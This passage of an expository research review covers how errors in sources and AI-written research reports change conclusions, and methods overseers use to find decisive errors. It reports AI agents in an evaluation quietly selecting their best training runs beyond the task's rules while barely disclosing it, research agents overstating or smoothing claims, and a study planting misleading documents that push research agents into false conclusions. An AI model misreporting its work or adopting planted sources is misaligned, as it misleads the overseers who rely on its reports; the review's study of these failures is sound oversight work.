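| Omitted years and weighting by country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
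| All three and a small copying error | −0.1% |

Each of the three problems alone lowers the average by 0.3 percentage points. Together they lower it by 2.2 points, more than the 0.9 points expected if their effects added up.

Most of the extra discrepancy comes from New Zealand, which had five years of high debt. Its economy grew by 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% in the four omitted years and by −7.6% in 1951, the only year that Reinhart and Rogoff used. The average for all five years is 2.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged over seven countries, weighting each equally, so 1951 made up a seventh of their result. If they had weighted every year equally, omitting the four years would have made little difference, because 1951 would have been one year among about a hundred. Restoring New Zealand's missing years, which are four of the 110 data points, and changing nothing else raises the published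 average from −0.1% to 1.4%. That removes about two thirds of the discrepancy.

An overseer looking for mistakes could easily have missed this. The formula is the clearest mistake of the three, and Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged it. But correcting it alone would have raised the average only to 0.3%, and growth would still have appeared to collapse above 90%. The weighting isn't clearly a mistake. Herndon and colleagues call it inappropriate, but they concede that 19 consecutive years in one country may not provide 19 times as much information as one year. With complete data, weighting by country gives 1.9%, close to their figure. The weighting distorted the result mainly by making it depend on a single year in New Zealand.

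The errors overturned the claim that growth collapses when debt exceeds 90% of output, but not the weaker claim that heavily indebted countries grow a little more slowly. After correction, countries with debt between 60% and 90% grew by 3.2% a year, compared with 2.2% for those above 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had always put more weight on medians, which a single extreme year affects less. Their published medians showed growth falling from 2.9% to 1.6% above the threshold. When they corrected the data and kept their own weighting, it fell only to 2.5%. No version of the calculation shows that debt causes the slower growth, since recessions also raise debt by cutting tax revenue and increasing public spending.

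### The letter about opioid addiction

A correct number can also lead to a wrong conclusion if people apply it to the wrong situation. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among the patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction.

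In 2017, Leung and colleagues looked up the 608 papers that had cited the letter. According to The Daily Beast's *How a Doctor's Letter Kicked Off America's Opioid and Heroin Crisis*, 439 of them (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. One paper, quoted by CBS News, claimed that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

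The omission matters because the patients had received opioids during brief hospital stays, as NPR Illinois (2017) explains. Doctors later prescribed the same kinds of drugs for months or years to people with bad backs or arthritis. The letter contains no information about such patients, and Jick hadn't followed the hospital patients after they went home. Becker, in a 2017 *BMJ* editorial, calls the letter itself flawed. But its conclusion was limited to hospital patients, and the authors who cited it left out that limit.

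Checking the number would not have revealed the problem, because the papers reported it correctly. Someone rating the accuracy of the quotations might have called the omission a minor error, since the letter does state that addiction was rare. Raters judge how far a statement departs from its source, but how much the departure matters depends on what the author concludes from it. Leaving out the word "hospital" might be harmless in a paper on pain relief after surgery, but in a paper recommending opioids for chronic pain, it could remove the only reason to doubt that the evidence applied.

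Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by making doctors less worried about addiction. That is plausible, but citation counts don't measure how many prescriptions resulted. Citations of the letter rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin was introduced in 1995. The letter may have helped to sell the drug, but the drug's marketing may also have led more people to cite the letter.

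### Which errors are most likely to matter?

The clearest warning sign is a conclusion that relies on few sources. When Xu, Fan and colleagues removed retracted trials from meta-analyses, the odds that the effect would change direction were 2.6 times as high in those with ten trials as in those with 20 or more.

The number of sources can be misleading, however, if one of them has most of the influence. Ginell, Henschel and colleagues (2023), in *Unreliable Findings Due to Miscalculations and Errors*, re-examined a meta-analysis of school programmes against childhood obesity. It had found that the programmes lowered children's body mass index (weight relative to height) by 0.39 points on average. One study had 35.8% of the weight and an apparent reduction of 1.00 point, so it alone accounted for about 0.36 of the 0.39 points. The study hadn't reported the figures needed to calculate its weight,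 and its own authors had found no significant effect.

The same meta-analysis contained another error, which looks worse. For a different study, the reviewers had apparently entered changes in body weight, in kilograms, instead of changes in body mass index. When Ginell and colleagues removed the first study and corrected the second, the average effect shrank to −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Almost all of that change came from removing the first study, which by itself brought the average to about −0.05.

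A small error can also easily change a conclusion about rare events. Xu, Yu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 100 patients, half of whom receive a treatment. Two treated patients and one untreated patient die, so the treatment appears to double the risk of death. If a reviewer records only one death in the treated group, the difference disappears. If the deaths were 40 and 20, the same error would change the ratio only from 2 to 1.95. Serious side effects are usually rare, and fewer trials report them. This may be why removing retracted trials reversed 11.6% of results about harms but only 8.0% of results about benefits.

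Several kinds of error in one analysis are another bad sign. Among the meta-analyses that Xu, Yu and colleagues corrected, the effect changed by at least half in 12.8% of those with two or more kinds of error, compared with 3.2% of those with one kind. That comparison is based on only 13 large changes, and analyses with more kinds of error may have had more errors overall. But Reinhart and Rogoff's figures show that errors can also make each other worse. An overseer who has found one mistake to be harmless shouldn't assume it is still harmless after finding a second.

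How obvious an error looks is a much poorer guide to whether it changes the conclusion. The kilograms in the obesity study and the missing rows in the debt spreadsheet are embarrassing mistakes, but correcting either one alone would not have changed the conclusion. The errors that did change conclusions were less obvious: a study given too much weight, four missing years, and a missing word about where the patients were.

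## What kinds of error do AI research reports contain?

The easiest error to notice in an AI research report is a reference to a work that doesn't exist, because looking it up is enough to reveal the problem. Real sources that don't support the claim are harder to notice, and conclusions that go further than the sources do are harder still. The hardest to notice is a false conclusion that follows correctly from a false source, because checking the references won't reveal it.

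### Fabricated references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and the journal archive PubMed Central. They estimate that papers in these four collections contained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues extracted the titles of 111 million references, searched two large databases for similar titles, and found matches for 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, and the researchers searched for the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references still went unmatched, for example because no database listed them. The rate of unmatched references had been fairly steady before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the researchers treated that rate as a baseline and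 counted only the excess as fabricated.

This method doesn't show whether an individual reference was invented or garbled. The title search allows for misspellings, and subtracting the baseline removes the usual number of mistakes. But if an AI tool distorts a real title beyond recognition, the reference still counts as fabricated. The data end in August 2025, so the figure for the whole year is based on the assumption that the trend continued.

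By that August, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. These rates are far lower than the roughly 17% of medical quotations that misstate a real source.

A second audit found even fewer papers with fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz and colleagues reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that one biomedical paper in 458 cited a non-existent work in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by at least 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every collection.

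The two teams distinguished invented references from garbled ones differently. Topaz and colleagues used AI to set aside formatting errors, such as informally shortened titles. They also verified only references with a DOI or PubMed ID (permanent identifiers for publications), according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). They would have missed fabricated references without an identifier. The true rate in biomedicine is probably between the two estimates.

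Most of the errors an audit reports can also come from the audit itself. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects its own earlier version, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The software had read the citations from PDF files, where it lost spaces and ran identifiers together with the text that followed. İlter then read the reference lists from the papers' source files, reviewed the doubtful entries individually, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

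Nine of those 13 mixed real and invented details. One had the correct identifier for a well-known paper on the Self-Refine method, but made-up authors and a title longer than the real one. Anyone who follows the identifier reaches a real paper on the right subject and may conclude that the reference is fine. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

Fabricated references are easy to notice only if readers look them up, and many expert readers don't. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

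Checking a few references doesn't show that the rest are real, because fabricated ones usually appear among many real ones. Even the worst paper in İlter's sample had only seven fabricated references out of 336. But 11 of the sample's 13 fabricated references were in two papers, so one confirmed fabrication is a good reason to look up the rest of that paper's references. A suspect reference needs confirming first, because manual checking in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references as fabricated.

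All of these audits cover papers that people submitted under their own names, often after using AI for writing or for finding literature. A research agent that searches the web cites pages it has just found, so its links mostly work, but the pages may not support its claims.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents built on 14 language models, using questions from a pool of 130. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, checked whether each link worked and downloaded the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts.

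Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, the cited page was on topic in 81% to 96% of cases but supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). An overseer who clicks on the links and glances at the pages would therefore approve nearly everything, including many unsupported claims.

These support rates may be too low. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the judge uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so if an agent wrote two sentences of its own reasoning and then one sentence with a source, all three had to match the source.

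The amount of text the judge received could matter even more. The judge, a language model, received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words, when judging whether the page was on topic. Onweller and colleagues don't state whether it received the same shortened text when judging support. If it did, it would have failed every claim whose evidence appeared further down the page, where most of a scientific paper's detailed results are. People reviewed 50 to 100 judgments to calibrate the judge, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. I would treat 39% to 77% as a lower estimate of how often the sources support the claims, and wouldn't compare it directly with the error rates of human authors.

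In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (actions such as running a search) from 2 to 150. For GPT-5.4, the share of claims that were supported fell from 79% with a limit of two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. At every setting, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic.

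Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to keep track of which source contains what. That may be right, but an agent that has searched only twice may also make fewer and simpler claims. An agent that searches for longer may cite longer documents, which would look worse if the judge saw only the start of each one. The samples may also be small. The paper doesn't give the number of claims behind each percentage, but the figures for Claude are consistent with fewer than 50 per setting. Still, the experiment suggests that an overseer shouldn't take a long search as a sign that the individual claims are well supported.

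A related error is even harder to see because the number in the report is real but belongs to a different experiment, measure or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this was true of about four in five of the unsupported numbers in a sample of papers by research agents.

### Smoothing

A report's conclusion can be too strong even when every citation is accurate. Suppose the agent in the school bus example finds three studies. Two report that electric buses save money in mild climates, and the third that the savings disappear in cold winters. If the agent writes that electric buses save money and cites all three, a reader who opens either of the first two will find support for the claim. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence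 and has support from some of them, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

To measure smoothing, a language model first extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any qualifications. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another for evidence that contradicts or limits it. The program then groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on cost, for example, appear together whether or not they support the conclusion.

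Finally, a judge (GPT-5) rates from 1 to 5 how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence. A score of 1 means the conclusion can stay as it is, and 2 means it needs an extra caveat. At 3, something important has to change, such as the scope or the degree of certainty. At 4, the conclusion has to become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and at 5 it needs replacing. Singha Roy and colleagues call claims scoring 3 or more materially smoothed, and those scoring 4 or 5 severely smoothed.

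They scored reports from seven systems on four sets of research questions. These are the results for the largest set, with 65 questions about AI research:

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
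| DR Tulu (open-source) | 61% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | Not known |

Systems differ widely. More than a third of Gemini's main conclusions needed recasting or replacing, compared with about one in forty of Sol's. Gemini also wrote the longest reports and cited about 39 documents in each, while Luna cited about nine. But the number of sources doesn't explain much by itself. When Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports from the same system, those with more documents had only slightly more smoothing.

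Smoothing was more pronounced for some kinds of question. If a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the user is assuming that one of them is, and the agent may drop the qualifications that make the choice difficult. Smoothing was also a problem in broad overviews, where an agent may stretch one finding to cover a whole topic. The school district's question about its buses is of the first kind, as are many questions people ask before making a decision.

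Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring errors. An agent may combine findings that nobody has tested together, for example by concluding that three techniques will work in combination because each makes a model faster on its own. It may present a result from one setting as a general rule. Or it may present a partial solution as a complete one, for example by claiming that a new training method "fundamentally resolves" a difficulty when the cited sources show that the method only reduces it.

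#### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the claims themselves without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score to 56% of claims and a score within one point to 93%.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because most scores are between 1 and 4 and a one-point difference can decide whether a claim counts as materially smoothed. The first rater gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims GPT-5 scored that high. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. The first rater's average scores were 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, while GPT-5's were 1.71 and 3.04.

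The ranking of those systems is more reliable than the percentages, since the human rater and two other judge models all put Luna ahead of DR Tulu and DR Tulu ahead of Gemini. But the 73 claims came only from these three systems. The gap between the GPT and Claude models depends entirely on the scores GPT-5 gave, and GPT-5 comes from the same company as Luna and Sol.

#### Why agents smooth

One likely reason is that agents often don't read what they cite. On this set of questions, Luna opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited. For the rest, it used search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which may well leave out the limitations that authors discuss near the end of a paper. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 pages it cited, but it may have read more. Anthropic encrypts the text of the model's search results, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count only the pages it fetched in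 full.

An AI system can open a page it cites and still miss relevant evidence there. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited, but a separate model read them and returned only extracts relevant to what QUEST was looking for. If QUEST asks for evidence that an approach works, it may never receive the evidence against it.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by having Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again. In some runs, the models received the full text of every document that their first report had cited, and couldn't search the web. In some, they received instructions to state the conditions of each result, mention disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources justified it. The table gives the share of materially smoothed claims:

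| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change alone helped somewhat, but together they removed more than half of the material smoothing. This makes sense if a model needs both access to the qualifications in its sources and a reason to mention them. The reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long and contained only slightly fewer main conclusions, so they didn't score better by saying less.

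The instructions resemble the judge's scoring guide, so some of the improvement may come from cautious wording that suits the judge. The full documents also can't make up for evidence that the first search missed. Even with both changes, a quarter of Sonnet's conclusions were materially smoothed.

In a separate test, two models gained little from revising their own reports without new information. Luna and Sonnet 5 made the revisions, and GPT-5 graded the results against lists of points that experts had written for each question. Luna's original reports scored 68.3 and Sonnet's 64.4. Revising without sources raised the scores by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. Revising with the full cited documents raised them by 4.1 and 9.7 points. Revising with just the evidence that the smoothing program had extracted raised them by 4.4 and 12.0 points, although this evidence was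 only a tenth as long as the full documents for Luna and a fifth as long for Sonnet.

The test shows that a short collection of evidence for and against each main conclusion can be as useful as the full sources. An overseer could also use one instead of reading 20 papers. The test doesn't show directly that the revisions removed smoothing, because the experts' lists measure a report's overall quality.

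### When one fault decides the result

In some AI reports, a single error accounts for most of the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a 2026 test of whether AI can automate AI research, run by Owen of the research group Epoch AI. The agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their working notes showed they were aware of it. After Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

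Selecting the best of several training runs can make a method look better than it is, because results vary by chance. If 20 identical runs have an average accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of one point, the best will typically reach about 72%. An agent that compares this run with an ordinary run of an older method can report a gain of two points even if the methods are equally good. The 72% is a real result and will match its source, so a checker will only find the error by asking how many other runs there were.

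In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied errors that originate in a source. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. Some looked like papers from prestigious institutions and others like news articles, blogs or social media posts. They kept only the documents that five language models with web search, including the one that wrote them, all identified as misleading. They then placed these documents among the search results of two open-source research agents, each run with three different language models.

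None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Planting more documents made little difference, and the average never exceeded 61%. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it as its own. The automatic judge agreed with human raters on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

The timing mattered more than the number of documents. When the agents encountered the misleading documents before or during their research, 40% to 44% of reports adopted the false conclusion. This rose to 85.5% when the agents encountered them just before writing, presumably because no later research could contradict them. Documents styled as scientific papers succeeded more often (61%) than social media posts (37.5%).

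Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues supplied the documents as local files because they couldn't insert anything into its web searches. This may have made the documents more persuasive, since an agent has some reason to trust files from its user.

These percentages apply only once an agent has found a misleading document, and they don't measure how often that happens. Zhu and colleagues also designed each document to support a complete answer to the question, whereas a typical bad source affects only part of an argument. Still, the result is worrying because models had recognised all of these documents as misleading when asked to check them individually. The agents apparently didn't apply the same scrutiny while writing a report.

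Asking the agents to corroborate important claims helped only partly. Without any protection, one of the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of its reports, depending on the language model. The instruction to corroborate lowered the rate to 37–57%. Using a second agent instead to check the finished report claim by claim resulted in a rate of 20–58%. With both measures, the rate was 15% for the best model but 62% for the worst, perhaps because the second agent searched the same sources and found the misleading documents again.

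An overseer who checks the references in such a report won't notice the error, because the source exists and supports the claim.

None of these studies measures what share of the errors in AI reports overturn the conclusion. The audits of references don't record what each reference was for, and Onweller and colleagues give every claim the same weight. The closest figure is the share of main conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues rated as severely smoothed, from 2% to 35% on the largest set of questions. But they compared conclusions with the cited documents and didn't trace which smaller errors had led to those conclusions. A conclusion that faithfully reflects a false source could receive a perfect score. To find the missing figure, researchers would have to correct the errors in a sample of AI reports and rework each conclusion, as Xu, Yu and colleagues did with meta-analyses of side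 effects.

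## How can one tell how much a conclusion depends on a claim?

The basic method, the removal test, is to suppose that a claim is false, keep everything else the same, and check whether the conclusion still follows. If the school district's diesel buses are 9 years old on average instead of 13, the case for electric buses doesn't change. But if there is no state grant, diesel buses are cheaper and the recommendation no longer follows.

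Most errors in a number don't change the conclusion. If the grant were $119,000, the agent's figure would be false but the recommendation would still hold. It is more useful to work out the value at which the conclusion changes, $80,000 for the grant, and consider how likely the true figure is to be lower.

Supposing a claim false is different from deleting it, which only treats it as unproven. Say the bus report had added that another district saved money by switching. Without that sentence, the calculation still supports the recommendation. But if the other district actually lost money, the overseer has a reason to doubt the calculation too.

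If a check finds that the cited page doesn't mention the claim, the overseer has lost the evidence for it and should test the conclusion with the claim deleted. If a better source contradicts the claim, the overseer should negate it instead. Before any check, negation is the better guide because it shows how much damage an error could do.

Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, describes five tests of this kind that the philosopher Douglas Walton collected. Four of them differ in whether they treat a premise as false or merely unproven, and in whether they check that the conclusion then has no support or too little. Too little support is usually the right standard for an overseer, because a recommendation to spend $14 million can be unsafe even if it still has some support.

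### Drawing the claims as a graph

A graph of the claims makes the removal test easier to apply to a long report. The conclusion goes at the top, and the claims that directly support it go beneath it. Each of those claims has its own supporting claims beneath it, and the graph continues down to claims that rest only on a source or an observation. In the bus report, the date of the first electric bus, the asthma claim and the drivers' preferences have no path to the conclusion, so the overseer can set them aside.

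The next step is to check, for each statement supported by several claims, whether it needs all of them. Philosophers call premises linked if they support a conclusion only in combination, and convergent if each supports it independently. The bus prices, the grant and the yearly savings are linked, because the calculation needs all of them. If the agent had based the fuel saving on both a manufacturer's trial and another district's fuel bills, those two claims would be convergent.

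ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* explains that one false premise is enough to refute a linked argument, whereas a critic has to test convergent arguments separately. An error in the grant figure therefore defeats the case for its conclusion, but an error in the manufacturer's trial may not.

Some arguments don't fit neatly into either category. In *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, Yu and Zenker (2022) discuss the argument that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Each observation is some evidence by itself, and together they are more convincing. Yu and Zenker object that the usual tests classify such arguments by judging how strong they would be without one premise, although philosophers are supposed to identify an argument's structure before evaluating it.

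That is a problem for a theory of argument, but much less of one for an overseer, who wants to know how strong the argument would be without a given claim. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) argues that the distinction applies mainly to types of support and only indirectly to whole arguments. Estimating how much a claim matters is often easier than deciding which category it belongs to.

### Birnbaum importance

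Engineers have a measure for a similar problem, which is how much a machine depends on one of its parts. Birnbaum importance, named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the probability that the machine works if the part works, minus the probability that it works if the part fails. For a claim X and a conclusion C, the formula is:

I(X) = P(C given that X is true) − P(C given that X is false)

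A value of 1 means the conclusion is true if the claim is true and false if the claim is false. A value of 0 means the claim makes no difference to whether the conclusion is true.

Suppose the district concludes that it can run electric buses from next September. This requires A, that the grant will arrive in time. It also requires a way to charge the buses, so at least one of these must be true: B, that the depot's present power supply is strong enough, or D, that the power company will install a stronger one by September. Assume that A, B and D are independent and have probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7.

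The chance that B and D are both false is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the chance that at least one is true is 0.94. The conclusion therefore has a probability of 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893.

| Claim | Probability of the conclusion if the claim is true | If it is false | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the grant arrives in time | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| B: the present supply is enough | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.285 |
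| D: the new supply is ready | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

A is by far the most important. It comes first as long as B and D are each more likely true than false, whatever their exact probabilities.

In this example, a claim's importance depends on the probabilities of the other claims, not on its own. B makes a difference only if A is true and D is false, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. D is less important than B because B, its substitute, is more likely to be true than D. If the power company had already installed the new supply, D would be certain and B's importance would fall to zero.

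Birnbaum importance is closely related to dependence. If B is false, the conclusion's probability falls from 0.893 to 0.665, so its dependence on B is 0.228, which is B's importance multiplied by B's probability (0.285 × 0.8). The drop is smaller than the importance because 0.893 already includes the chance that B is false. Neither measure is enough to decide which claim to check first, since A is also the least likely of the three to be wrong.

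The table also shows the main weakness of testing claims one at a time. If B and D are both false, the district has no way to charge its buses and the conclusion is certainly wrong. But if only one of them is false, the conclusion is still more likely than not, so an overseer who tests them separately might decide that the conclusion depends on neither. Treated as a pair, B and D have an importance of 0.95, slightly more than A. Engineers call A alone, and B and D together, minimal cut sets, meaning sets of failures that are just enough to stop the whole system from working.

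Testing every group of claims soon becomes impractical. A report with 12 claims has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, while one with 100 claims has 4,950 and 161,700. With a graph, the overseer can concentrate on groups in which one claim could replace another.

### Removing data from an analysis

Statisticians apply the removal test to data with a leave-one-out analysis, in which they repeat a calculation without each study or data point in turn and look for large changes. This would have revealed the one study of school obesity programmes that produced almost the whole average effect. Another version is to remove the retracted trials from a medical meta-analysis, as Xu, Fan and colleagues did.

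Leave-one-out analysis can miss a group of data points that affects the result only when the points are removed together, and testing every group is rarely possible. Broderick, Giordano and Meager calculate that rerunning an analysis without each possible set of four points from a dataset of 400 would take over a billion runs, or more than 33 years at one second per run (*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, 2020).

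The method finds an influential group of data points without trying every possible group. It gives each point a weight of 1, where a weight of 0 would mean removing the point. It then uses calculus to find ψ, the rate at which the result changes as that point's weight changes. Removing the point changes the result by about −ψ, and removing several points changes it by about the sum of their individual effects. The software ranks the points by influence and selects them from the top until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the result. The statistician then repeats the analysis once without the selected points. If the result reverses, the smallest group that can reverse it is no larger than this one, and may be smaller.

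Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known experiments in economics. These are three of the results:

| Effect | Original estimate (standard error) | Observations to remove to reverse its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Access to small loans on business profit, Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Medicaid on the chance of reporting health that isn't poor, Oregon | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) |
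| Cash transfers on poor households' consumption, Mexico (last period) | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.6%) |

One household out of 16,561 determined whether loans appeared to lower or raise profits. But the original estimate was smaller than its standard error, so a careful reader would not have relied on its sign. The more worrying result is that removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant increase in profits.

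The Medicaid estimate was more than five times its standard error, which would normally count as strong evidence, yet removing fewer than 1% of the participants reversed it. A standard error measures how much a result would vary between random samples, not how much it depends on a few particular people. Broderick and colleagues found that this fragility arises when an effect is small compared with the variation in the data, even if the sample is large and has no extreme values.

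A fragile result may still be true. The software picks the most damaging points with hindsight, and nothing suggests that they contain errors. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping such results but applying them more cautiously to somewhat different populations. The method considers only missing data, and a badly mistyped number could do more damage than a missing one. An overseer with access to the data can still use the list of influential points to decide which rows to check.

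### Decisive errors in agent runs

When an AI agent fails at a task, a more direct test is to correct one step in its log and see whether the agent then succeeds. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it would turn failure into success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest.

The decisive error may be far from where the failure becomes visible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that had to count the films shared by two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent compared that ranking with the second list but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place. The wrong count appeared at step 19, when the system answered five instead of six.

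Finding such errors is slow work for people. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Language models did poorly at first. With GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time (random guessing would have scored about 21%), and the best method for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time (random guessing, about 12%).

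Deng and colleagues later raised the accuracy of naming the exact step to 52.7% on the same dataset. Their program has a language model draw a graph of which steps used the results of which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses among the candidates. When the same model read the whole log and named a step, it was right 17.9% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the method rather than a better model.

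On 300 runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, the program's accuracy reached 80.3%, but that figure needs more caution. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset was built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. The location of each error is therefore certain, but the insertion can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time. It found the inserted error in 95% of runs from one agent system and 100% from another.

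Xu and Gao report that models that hadn't trained on the dataset made little use of these traces, so the 80.3% may be genuine. Inserted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones, so 52.7% is the safer estimate for an ordinary failed run.

Experts often disagree about which step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 runs differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code. If a model names a different step from the label, that step may be an equally good place to correct the run.

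*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests corrections by carrying them out, so it doesn't need labels. The study used 62 failed runs by small models doing office work for a simulated online shop. A second model read each log, chose one step and proposed a different action. The program restored the shop to its state just before that step, substituted the new action, and let the original agent continue from there, repeating this five times. As a control, it also ran the agent five times from the same point with the original action, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt.

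The control was necessary. In one run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models proposed a better email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Another model changed a refund amount, and the agent failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with the original amount.

The best of the 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control and the weakest by 32.3, but the differences between models were too small to be reliable. There were five runs that no model could repair. Agreement with the other models about the decisive step was only a rough guide to success. GPT-6 Astra, for example, chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

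The same approach could work for research reports. An overseer could correct one claim, have the agent rework its conclusion several times, and compare the results with reruns without the correction. The results would be harder to judge than those of the shop tasks, which have a definite right outcome. An agent that has already reached a conclusion might also find new reasons for it.

Some failures have no decisive wrong action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for a step after which the goal was out of reach, a stricter definition than Zhang and colleagues'. They could confirm one in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. By convention, such a run is labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always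 names the last step therefore scored 67% to 96% on their data.

### Missing premises and shared sources

An omission is also hard to find in a report, because there is no sentence to remove. Some omissions are unstated premises. In Yu's example, someone infers that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda, which relies on the rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. To find such premises, an overseer can ask, for each link in the graph, why the claim is relevant to the statement it supports. The overseer can then add the answer to the graph as a new claim and test it like the others.

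In the bus report, this year's fuel saving is relevant to the lifetime cost only if fuel and electricity prices stay roughly the same for 12 years. The report doesn't mention that premise, but its conclusion depends on it. Citing the letter on addiction as evidence about chronic pain also relied on an unstated premise.

This method is less likely to expose the missing cost of the chargers, because no link in the graph leads to them. The overseer needs a separate list of what a complete calculation would include, from general knowledge or from an expert who hasn't read the report. For omitted evidence, the overseer can reverse the removal test and ask whether the conclusion would survive if a well-conducted study had found the opposite. If it wouldn't, searching for such a study may be a better use of time than checking the report's studies again.

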